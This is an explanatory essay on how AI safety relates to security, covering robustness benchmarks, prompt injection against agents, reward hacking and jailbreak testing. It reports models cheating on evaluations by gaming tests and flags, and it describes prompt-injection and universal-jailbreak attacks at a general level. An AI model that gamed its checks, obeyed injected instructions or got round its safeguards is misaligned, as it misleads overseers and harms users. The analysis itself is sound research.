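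### Four cases

The first two cases in this table come from Lin and colleagues' discussion of self-driving cars.

| Case | Intent test | Direction test | Method test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A downpour blinds a driverless car | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Somebody sends a driverless car a false GPS signal | Security | Security for the car, safety for anybody it hits | Security |
| A company leaks training data by mistake | Safety | Unclear | Either |
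| Users provoke a chatbot for fun | Unclear | Both | Mostly security |

In the downpour case, nobody intended the rain to blind the car, and the danger is to people on the road. Engineers can estimate how often it rains that hard on the car's routes and measure how well the cameras work when it does. The rain may be severe, but nobody is directing it at the angle from which the cameras see worst.

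An attacker who broadcasts a false GPS signal can make a self-driving car miscalculate its position. The intent and method tests both point to security. The direction test does too at first, but it points to safety if the car leaves the road and hits somebody. The classification may not matter much to the remedy, because a car that compares its GPS position with its cameras and wheel sensors can detect either a forged signal or a broken receiver.

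The intent test may also be impossible to apply when it would be most useful. An engineer who sees that a car has lost its position may not yet know whether the receiver has failed or somebody is forging the signal, and the car has to stop safely before anyone finds out.

Under the intent test, a data leak that nobody intended is a safety problem, but many people would call it a security problem. Even Lin and colleagues quote with approval a definition of security from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that includes resilience against leaks of a model's source code. Such leaks can result from an employee's carelessness as well as from theft.

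The direction test is no clearer. The people in the data suffer the harm, as in other safety problems, but the system's confidentiality failed, and no outsider made it fail. For the method test, developers can measure the average rate at which a model repeats training records in ordinary conversations. But once the records are public, one hostile reader may be enough to do the damage, and the company cannot get the records back.

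Accidental leaks happen often enough that a classification should account for them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes both accidental and deliberate violations of privacy. In one accidental case, Samsung employees gave confidential material to OpenAI when they used ChatGPT to help with programming. Deliberate violations include attacks that reveal whether a person's record was in the training data.

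Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016, and it became offensive within 16 hours. Qi and colleagues cite Tay in discussing the grey area between adversarial and ordinary use, where casual users give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. Such users intend to provoke the chatbot but not necessarily to cause harm, since some may want an outrageous reply without thinking about who else will read it.

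Under the direction test, offensive messages are a safety problem because they harm their readers, and manipulation of the chatbot by outsiders is a security problem. The method test is the most useful here because people playing with a chatbot can try one provocation after another until something works, and then repeat it. Developers should plan for that whether the people are malicious or just bored.

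Tay and the fault in the online service both show that the intent test sorts events, such as a particular failure on a particular day, much better than it sorts weaknesses. The fault that ten customers a day trigger by chance is the same one the attacker exploits, and it existed before any of them encountered it. A researcher trying to remove it would be working on safety and security at once.

### Coding risks by intent

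The *AI Risk Repository*, a database of risks described by other authors, applies a version of the intent test on a large scale. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain it. Slattery and colleagues searched for papers and reports that classify AI risks, and added others that experts recommended. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

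The classification of causes started from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2016) and was revised over three rounds until it could accommodate the collected risks. Each risk is labeled by who or what caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arises before or after people start using the system. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. The coders followed the original sources' wording and tried not to guess at intentions.

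Of the 1,725 entries, 1,480 could be coded in this way. The rest mostly gave too little information or did not describe a risk. The shares of the coded risks were:

- intentional, 35 percent;
- unintentional, 35 percent;
- other, 30 percent.

"Other" includes descriptions that do not make the intent clear and risks that could arise intentionally or unintentionally. One example is an AI system that infringes people's privacy through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws. "Other" and the entries that nobody could code together make up about 40 percent of all 1,725 entries, although some of those entries were not really risks.

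The share of risks that are intentional, 35 percent, is not the same as the share that belongs to security. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and an AI system can be the one pursuing it. Human decisions account for about 23 of the 35 percentage points and AI systems for at least 8. The human part includes risks from people who use AI to harm others or deliberately design a biased system, neither of which has to involve an attack on an AI system.

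The percentages are shares of descriptions in the literature, so they do not measure how often accidents and attacks happen. A document that splits fraud into ten subcategories can add ten intentional risks, while another that treats bias as one subject adds only one. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent coders would assign the same labels. Even so, the 30 percent shows that people who set out to classify AI risks often described them without saying whether anyone would intend the harm, or described harms that could happen either way.

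News reports of actual incidents might be easier to code, because someone has tried to find out what happened. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 265,000 reports into some 54,000 incidents. A language model proposed labels for a sample of 2,285 incidents. Two experts then reviewed these and labelled each incident independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement across the labels was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable, though the model's suggestions may have biased both experts towards the same answer.

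Zhang and colleagues then trained language models on most of the expert labels and tested them on the rest. The best model labelled intent correctly in 79 percent of incidents, and the one they used for the full collection did so in 78 percent. Roughly one in five intent labels in the full collection is therefore probably wrong. The scheme they describe also has no equivalent of the MIT database's "other", so incidents such as Tay's have to be labelled either intentional or unintentional.

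Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18 percent of the classified risks, fraud and manipulation 12 percent, and weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them 9 percent. A model assigned these subject labels too, and it was less accurate on detailed subjects than on intent, so small differences mean little. But news coverage of deliberate harm seems to involve AI as the attacker's tool more often than as the target. The intent test would classify the cases where AI is the tool as security, while the direction test would classify many of them as safety because the harm is to the world.

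### Rival ways to divide the field

Under these tests, safety and security are separate categories, but some writers place one inside the other. In the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, safety is the wider category, and its definition includes preventing an AI system from "being used for nefarious purposes". Qi and colleagues cite Thacker (2023) for the opposite view in the security community, that AI safety is part of AI security.

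One argument for Thacker's arrangement is that an attacker can often cause deliberately what would otherwise happen by accident. The fault in the online service is an example, and so is the false GPS signal, which causes the kind of error a broken receiver might. If almost any accident has a deliberate counterpart, a security team with a broad enough threat model would eventually look at most of the same failures. But it might give them the wrong priority. A lending model that rejects good applicants unnoticed does harm every day without any attacker, and a team that ranks problems by what an adversary could gain may never address it.

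Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, makes a related claim, that safety depends on security. Tallam keeps the two fields separate: security protects data, models and the processes around them, while safety covers transparency, accountability, alignment and long-term harm. Tallam argues that security has to come first because an attacker can undo the rest. For instance, an attacker may be able to manipulate a carefully aligned model with inputs designed to mislead it. Tallam is affiliated with a security company, Sentinel.AI, and so has a professional interest in this conclusion.

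The argument is sound where an adversary exists and can reach the system. Qi and colleagues agree that security is often a precondition for safety. That doesn't mean security should always come first, because a perfectly protected car can still fail to detect obstacles in a downpour. Lin and colleagues make the same objection with the example of a bank vault, which is useless if its foundations are unsound. They also note that security depends on safety, since attackers can exploit a predictable bias in a model.

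Qi and colleagues report that Khlaaf (2023) proposes separating alignment, system safety and security. The other arrangements tend to hide the difference between alignment and system safety. A model can do just what its designers and users want and still be part of a dangerous system, for example if a hospital sends the model's correct warnings to a screen that nobody watches. The hospital would need to change how it uses the model, which is traditional work for safety engineers, rather than improve the model's alignment.

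In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and use tools, Qi, Li and colleagues divide the subject in a somewhat similar way. They are a different group from the one that proposed the direction and method tests. They pair safety with robustness and privacy with system security, and treat value alignment and fairness as context outside both pairs. Two of the four pillars in Lin's slides therefore no longer fall under safety. Robustness still does, but the survey's measures of trustworthiness include how often attacks succeed, so the term covers attacks as well as conditions such as bad weather.

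## Robustness research on both sides of the line

Lin and colleagues list robustness to changes in natural conditions under safety and robustness to adversaries under security. These are two research programmes, and researchers disagree about which one "robustness" means when used alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that papers on image recognition often used the word to mean resistance to adversaries. Speech researchers worked mostly on street noise, wind and background chatter, which were pervasive and remained unsolved problems.

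### Changes that nobody chose

Distribution shift can be as simple as fog, but it can also be hard to notice. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) mentions models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on markers specific to certain hospitals and so did poorly at new ones. Such a marker is a *spurious feature*, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why it is right.

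Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C as a standard benchmark for the simpler kind of shift. They started with test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and compare image classifiers, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. They asked developers not to train on these corruptions, since earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur did not carry over to others. The benchmark is meant to show how a classifier performs under conditions its developers did not prepare it for.

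The score compares a classifier with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the classifier's error rates at the five levels of one corruption, and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's, then

corruption error = (*E*₁ + … + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + … + *A*₅)

and the overall score is the mean over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a later network, got 23.9 percent of clean images wrong, against AlexNet's 43.5 percent, and its overall score was 76.7 percent. That looks like progress in robustness, but most of it came from ResNet-50 being better at images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second score, in which they subtracted each network's clean error rate first, so that only the extra errors due to corruption counted. ResNet-50 scored 105 percent, which means that corruption did slightly more damage to it than to AlexNet. Some larger networks did better, and the best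 of those they describe scored about 80 percent.

ImageNet-C gives every corruption equal weight, so a score doesn't predict how well a model will perform in any particular car or camera. But the score is an average over conditions that nobody chose in order to cause errors. The intent, direction and method tests all classify this work as safety.

The method test is less clear when researchers care about particular groups of cases. Some train a model to do as well as possible on whichever group it handles worst, which might be the patients of one hospital. This is a worst-case aim even though there is no attacker. Qi, Li and colleagues, in their survey of AI agents, treat it as the usual aim of work on natural shifts.

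### Changes chosen to cause an error

An adversarial example usually starts as a picture that a model classifies correctly. A program then searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the model answer wrongly. Researchers limit the size of the change, for instance to 8 steps per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and people often cannot see the difference. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the search.

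Corruption scores and robust accuracy are different kinds of evidence. Anyone who runs the same classifier on ImageNet-C should get about the same score, but robust accuracy depends on how well the attack program searches for harmful changes to each picture. If it finds none, a better program still might, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a stronger attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new attacks often defeated new defences quickly.

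When someone makes an adversarial example to get past a face-recognition lock, the intent and method tests point to security. The direction test does too, at least until the intruder gets inside. But researchers make most adversarial examples, and they don't intend to break into anything and may not be thinking about people who do. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that classifiers trained to resist attacks relied on features closer to the ones people see. This finding is about what models learn, so it would interest even someone who worried only about accidents.

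### Does progress on one help the other?

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, was useful for another purpose even though other researchers had already found a way around it. They tested it on sequences of images that changed slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or growing brighter. Training with the defence made a classifier change its answer 41 percent less often. This measures how consistent the answers are, not whether they are correct.

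Tsipras and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to resist attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and adversarial training, which here meant training the model on pictures altered in the most damaging way. A model with ordinary training classified 92.20 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

| Largest change to any pixel, out of 255 | Ordinary model, under attack | Adversarially trained model, unaltered pictures | Adversarially trained model, under attack |
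|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8 | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

At the largest change, training on altered pictures lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 13 points, and the model still failed on more than half of the attacked pictures. Mixing unaltered pictures into the training recovered about 5 of those points but lowered robust accuracy by about 4 points.

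Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with an artificial problem. Each case has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong clue that matches the label 95 percent of the time. It also has, say, 10,000 weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of only 0.03 in the direction of the label. One weak clue is almost useless, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01. That puts 0.03 three standard deviations from zero, so a model that uses the mean will be right more than 99 percent of the time.

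An attacker who can move every clue by 0.06 can turn the 0.03 into −0.03, which makes the model wrong more than 99 percent of the time. The same movement is too small to reverse the strong clue. A designer must therefore choose between accuracy above 99 percent that does not hold up under attack and 95 percent accuracy that does. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any model with at least 99 percent ordinary accuracy on this problem is right at most 19 percent of the time against such an attacker. More data would not remove this tradeoff, because it is a property of the problem.

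They built the problem so that no model could do well on both counts, and real pictures may not be like that, since people recognise both the altered and the unaltered versions. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, studied a case where a perfect model does exist and showed that training on altered examples can still increase ordinary error. They then found that robust self-training, which adds unlabelled examples after an earlier model has labelled them, reduced both ordinary and robust error on CIFAR-10. At least some of the tradeoff therefore seems to come from how developers train models and how much data they have.

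Both of these studies compare attacked pictures with ordinary ones. Moayeri and colleagues studied what adversarial training does when conditions change naturally. They compared 20 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, covering two kinds of attack at five strengths each, with ordinarily trained versions.

On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained models did about as well as expected from their accuracy on clean images. They did worse than expected on ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects in their own homes, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The blur and noise in ImageNet-C affect an object and its background alike, so a background that helped a model recognize the object before still helps a little, whereas ObjectNet removes the usual connection between objects and their backgrounds.

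In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues isolated the effect of the background by comparing accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same category with accuracy on objects pasted onto random ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7 percent of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, and one of the versions with the strongest adversarial training lost 18.9 percent.

Training a model against attacks can make it rely more on backgrounds, because spreading weight over more features, including spurious ones such as the background, limits what an attacker can do. Moayeri and colleagues show this for a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change the features by at most *ε* can move the total by at most *ε* times the size of the weights, where the measure of size depends on the kind of attack. If the limit is on the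 combined change across all features (the ℓ₂ norm), the size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. A single weight of 1 has size 1, while four weights of ¼ have size √(4 × 1/16) = ½, so the attacker can move the total only half as far.

If the limit applies to each feature separately (the ℓ∞ norm), the measure is the plain sum of the weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weights gains nothing. The experimental results roughly fit this. Nine of the ten models trained against the first kind of attack depended more on the background than ordinary models did, compared with five of the ten trained against the second. Moayeri and colleagues' theory allows for those five, since it predicts that models will also put weight on spurious features under a per-feature limit if those features are large enough.

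These results are mixed. Resistance to attack seems to carry over best to disturbances that resemble the attacks, such as small changes to pixels, and it can reduce accuracy when familiar objects appear in unfamiliar places. Methods that perform equally well on one set of corruptions do not always do so on another. In *Generalist++* (2025), six adversarial training methods scored between 73 and 76 percent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with the same network. On corrupted images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, five scored between 41 and 46 percent and the sixth scored under 20.

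### Models that take pictures and text

Most of that evidence comes from image classifiers that are small by present standards. Recent work on models that take both images and text has mostly kept the two programmes separate. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) calls adversarial robustness research "a distinct line of work" and adopts the approach of ImageNet-C instead. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 13 such models on 19 corruptions at five levels and found that the corruptions did not all degrade the models in the same way. A single average like ImageNet-C's could hide these differences.

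The vocabulary has become less consistent. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested 22 models in what it calls natural adversarial settings. Some of the pictures had misleading words superimposed on them, as an attacker might do, while others were unaltered photographs that are difficult for image models. The intent test would put the superimposed words under security and the difficult photographs under safety, but the paper calls both "adversarial".

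The two programmes have a practical reason to follow each other's work on robustness. Developers often build a picture-and-text model by joining a language model to an existing image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. Several models use the encoder from CLIP and may inherit its weaknesses to both fog and attackers. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) examines encoders that have already had adversarial training, and attributes the advantage of some of them under attack to earlier adversarial training on pictures and text from across the web.

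### Prompt injection in agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, search files or make payments. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of serving its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, where the user works against the developer's wishes.

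The weakness exists because a language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, whereas a conventional program usually keeps commands separate from data. Qi, Li and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the vulnerability in 2025.

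Prompt injection is to agents what adversarial examples are to image classifiers, and under all the tests it is initially a security problem. The harm is different, however, because a fooled agent may delete files or send somebody's records to a stranger instead of giving a wrong label. Under the direction test, some of that harm counts as a safety problem.

The weakness can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her email, and one message contains a colleague's note to himself to "delete the old drafts". If the agent takes this as an instruction and deletes her drafts, it has made the mistake that prompt injection exploits. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences, found that injections succeeded considerably more often when the user's own request was vague. Vague instructions are also a familiar problem in value alignment.

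### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Developers have proposed many defences against prompt injection and commonly report that hardly any attacks get through. They usually test against a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent ordinary office tasks and plants ready-made injections in the material it reads.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The defences included warnings added to the model's instructions, training on examples of attacks, separate detectors, and checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained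 to resist injections, rose from 2 percent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96 percent with adapted ones. Against PIGuard, the most resistant of the detectors, it was 71 percent.

They also held a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. In image recognition, a program that needs little compute finds adversarial examples better than any person can, so researchers can run it and compare scores. No program is yet as reliable against language models, which makes standard testing harder.

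Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. They assumed ample computing power, tested each defence on its own, and, when the defence was a detector, let the attacker see its confidence level. Security engineers normally make such assumptions so that a defence does not appear to work only because a particular attacker lacked resources. But the percentages do not predict how often attacks on a real company would succeed. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using them to rank the defences, because the tests differed between defences. They think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

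Later studies that put less effort into their attacks found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* uses a separate language model to revise the injections in a small number of attempts. In its tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the defence PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0 percent of the adapted ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, the gap was 11.5 points.

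PIGuard thus has scores of 0, 28 and 71 percent. The experiments differed in more than one way, but much of the spread probably reflects how hard the attacker tried. A corruption benchmark has no equivalent, since conditions such as fog do not change in response to better cameras on a car.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether an attacker could get a model to reveal secrets. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all revealed all three secrets, two of them within 10 rounds. Of nine defensive arrangements, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That is encouraging, but checking an answer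 for a known secret is easier than deciding whether an agent should send a particular email.

Other defences outside the model restrict what an agent may do, whatever it has read. *AutoDojo* found that some of these still gave protection when the attacker adapted. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for such defences still comes from fixed attacks, and that nobody has yet run a standard, independent test of them against attackers who know how they work. But it reports no result showing that they would fail as the others did.

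### One subject or two

Qi, Li and colleagues give the most practical argument for putting robustness with safety. They adopt Lin and colleagues' definitions of safety and security and add a grouping based on shared defences, which they call complementary to Lin's. Safety and robustness share defences such as limits on what an agent may do and training on a wider range of conditions. Security and privacy share access rules, encryption and monitoring.

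In their view, agents need both kinds of robustness because natural shifts cause failures that nobody notices and attackers exploit whatever weaknesses they can find. They add that robustness is not enough for safety, since an agent could work reliably in every condition and still pursue the wrong goal.

Some of the best defences work against both accidents and attacks. An agent that cannot pay out more than $100 without approval will do limited damage whether it misreads an invoice or a criminal sends it a fake one. But a spending limit is also an access rule, and Qi, Li and colleagues put access rules on the security side when they explain their grouping. They also recommend narrow permissions for agents under safety and robustness. Sorting by remedy therefore has the same problem as sorting by intent.

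The main argument for keeping safety and security research apart is that their test results are different kinds of evidence. A failure rate from ordinary use can predict future failures, but MetaSecAlign's 2 percent failure rate on fixed attacks was almost no help in predicting how it would do against an attacker who adapted. Nasr and colleagues argue that an attack test cannot prove a defence secure, only fail to break it, and that testers should try as hard as possible to break it.

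Confusing the two standards can also lead people to reject useful methods. Qi and colleagues, who proposed the direction and method tests, complain that critics dismiss alignment training because attackers can get around it, even though it reduces accidental harm. They compare it to adversarial logit pairing, which failed against attackers but made classifiers more stable on ordinary images.

It therefore seems sensible to study the same models for both kinds of failure but report the results separately. By testing how models trained to resist attacks handled natural changes, Moayeri and colleagues discovered that adversarial training increased reliance on backgrounds. A combined robustness score might have hidden this, since the gain against attackers could have cancelled out the loss in people's homes.

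## Value alignment, jailbreaks and misuse

Safety and security are harder to separate in chatbot training than in robustness research, where researchers can test a classifier in fog and against an attacker separately. The same training has to make a chatbot behave well for ordinary users and refuse to help criminals. Most researchers still class value alignment as safety, which is clearly right for its most typical failure.

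### Getting what the score measures

When alignment fails there is usually no attacker. The designers wanted one thing and training produced another.

Reward hacking is the clearest example. Suppose developers train a model to write programs by running ten tests on each program and rewarding the model for every test passed. On a hard problem, a real attempt at a solution passes eight tests, while a useless program that only recognises the tests and prints the expected answers passes all ten. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, so it pushes the model towards writing the useless program.

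The reward is *R* = *V* + *e*, where *V* is what the designers value and *e* is the error in their measurement of it. Training raises *R*, whether the increase comes from *V* or *e*. A more capable model can make this worse because it may find ways to raise *e* that a weaker one would miss.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can hack. In one test, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described in December 2025, a model attacks a practice network and collects "flags", short pieces of text that mark its progress. A flag is a stand-in for skill, so a model that got hold of one without breaking in would score the point anyway. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Cheating might still be rare within each evaluation, but nobody can blame it on a single careless test. (Strictly, these models were not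 earning any reward, because they were not in training at the time. The likeliest explanation is that similar shortcuts had paid off earlier.)

Developers can track such failures as an average rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra drew about half as many warnings for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This sort of work counts as safety under the intent, direction and method tests.

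### Teaching a model to refuse

A newly trained language model has learned to continue text, and it will produce a recipe for poison about as readily as one for soup. Developers therefore write a policy on what the model should not help with and collect requests that the policy forbids. Many of these requests come from red-teaming, in which people or other models act as attackers and look for requests that get bad answers.

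For each request, the developers write or choose a good reply, which may be a refusal or an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. They also need harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, paired with helpful replies. For example, a parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix should get an answer.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's settings *θ* to make the good replies more likely. In standard notation the aim is

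min over *θ* of E[−log *p*_θ(*y*|*x*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*

where *D* is the collection of requests *x* with their good replies *y*, and *p*_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to request *x*. With natural logarithms, a reply to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6 to the average, and one with a probability of 0.5 contributes only 0.7. Training therefore works hardest on the good replies that are still improbable.

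Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model should give low scores to both dangerous answers and needless refusals. Developers then test the trained model on new harmful and harmless requests, return to whichever step needs more work, and add filters that check users' messages and the model's answers.

Qi and colleagues point out that this is an average-case method. It lowers the chance of a bad reply to requests like those in *D*, which stays fixed during training. The formula does not account for requests deliberately designed to be unlike any in *D*.

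The same training can protect users from harm and hinder misuse. Suppose somebody asks how much of a common medicine would be dangerous. The person may be a father whose child has just swallowed some, may be thinking of self-harm, or may want to poison someone. The model cannot tell which from the request alone. A reply that gives the phone number of a poison centre, urges the person to get help and leaves out any advice on concealment protects the first two and is of little use to the third. Developers cannot apply the intent test to such a request, and they train one set of weights for all users.

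OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a group of tests that use conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intention, though the whole conversation may. Such a user could be an attacker or a person in danger, and the model has to respond safely to either.

Refusals also have a downside, mostly for ordinary users. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76 percent of requests that broke its rules and refused 0.08 percent of harmless ones. If those rates held for a million real requests, a thousand of them harmful, the model would give about 12 harmful answers and refuse about 800 harmless requests. These figures are only illustrative, because test requests are not a fair sample of real ones, but they show why developers hesitate to make a model stricter across the board.

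Developers do not always improve both rates together. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests to its programming tool much more reliably than the previous Sonnet, but also refused legitimate ones more often. A month later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. When the aim was to make something risky less harmful, some of its answers were still longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. OpenAI claims that Astra improves both rates.

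### When somebody gets round the refusal

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce output it was trained to withhold. Qi and colleagues class it as an attack on the system's integrity. Under the intent test, it is a security matter if the user means harm. The method test also puts it under security, because one reliable jailbreak is enough to defeat the training. The direction test classes the damage to the model's ability to refuse as a security matter and whatever the user does with the answer as a safety matter.

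A jailbreak is an unusual kind of break-in, because the attacker is often a customer who is allowed to send messages, and the model's weights don't change. It could equally be called an alignment failure. The developers wanted a model that refuses to help a poisoner however he asks, but theirs refuses only the ways of asking they had thought of. A car that recognises pedestrians only in clear weather has a similar defect, but in a jailbreak someone has deliberately looked for the failure.

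The classification of a remedy also depends on who is using the system. Lin and colleagues list training on human feedback and content filters as alignment mechanisms, and therefore as part of safety, but they put defence against jailbreaks under security. So the same filter is a safety mechanism when it stops a chatbot from volunteering something vile to a child, and a security mechanism when it blocks a fraudster who is trying to get a message past it.

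People sometimes evade a model's safeguards deliberately but without bad intent. For example, a nurse who is refused an answer about overdoses might reword the question until the model answers. She has bypassed a barrier on purpose, but most people would say that she had corrected the model's mistake. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A security engineer would not call those requests attacks, despite the bad intent.

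Testers handle jailbreaks much as security researchers handle software bugs. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that AISI's red team passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have also examined how far the usual procedures for disclosing software flaws can be adapted to AI safeguards.

### Refusals under expert attack

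Safeguards are far less effective against expert attacks than against plain requests. By December 2025, AISI had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Jailbreaking has become harder, at least in some cases. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model using a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

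These gains are uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on such tests, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. AISI also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered more.

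In spring 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem. In February, AISI had announced an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak.

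OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and reported that it refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains in the system card that it built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models do badly on them. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had not been used in Astra's training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

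A refusal rate of 91.5 percent also gives less protection against an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about a 59 percent chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, since the attacker learns from failures, and a company may close the attacker's account before the tenth. OpenAI accounts for repetition in a second test, which uses an automated attacker that adjusts its approach over several turns. If the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too. Both tests leave out the filters that surround the model in normal use and would make a real attack harder.

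A model can respond harmlessly to almost 99 percent of plain harmful requests and still be jailbroken by a skilled team within a working day. A school choosing a homework assistant would care mainly about how the model handles plain requests, while an official worried about biological weapons would care mainly about how well it resists skilled attackers.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, refusal training serves only one of its two purposes well. It still benefits everyone who uses the model as published, but it no longer does much to stop a determined criminal. As AISI observes, anyone can easily remove the refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot patch copies that other people already hold.

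### Does a harmless jailbreak matter?

Researchers who publish jailbreaks often show a chatbot explaining how to build a bomb. Critics reply that the instructions are naive and would not work, so nobody is in more danger. They judge a jailbreak only by the harm that results, so they consider one that yields a useless answer unimportant.

Qi and colleagues argue that refusal is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure whatever the answer contains. Security engineers often reason this way. If a stranger logs into a hospital's database and finds nothing sensitive, the login is still broken. On this view, researchers can study how to attack and defend refusals without establishing each time what a criminal could do with the reply. Qi and colleagues expect this work to prove useful as models become more powerful and the same failure produces more dangerous answers.

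The critics are right that bypassing a model's safeguards is a poor measure of danger. Developers forbid many things, including minor ones such as swearing. Even on serious subjects, harm depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the person can use it, and whether they could have found it elsewhere. AISI cautions that a model's compliance in its own test may not indicate risk, because the test does not capture whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice.

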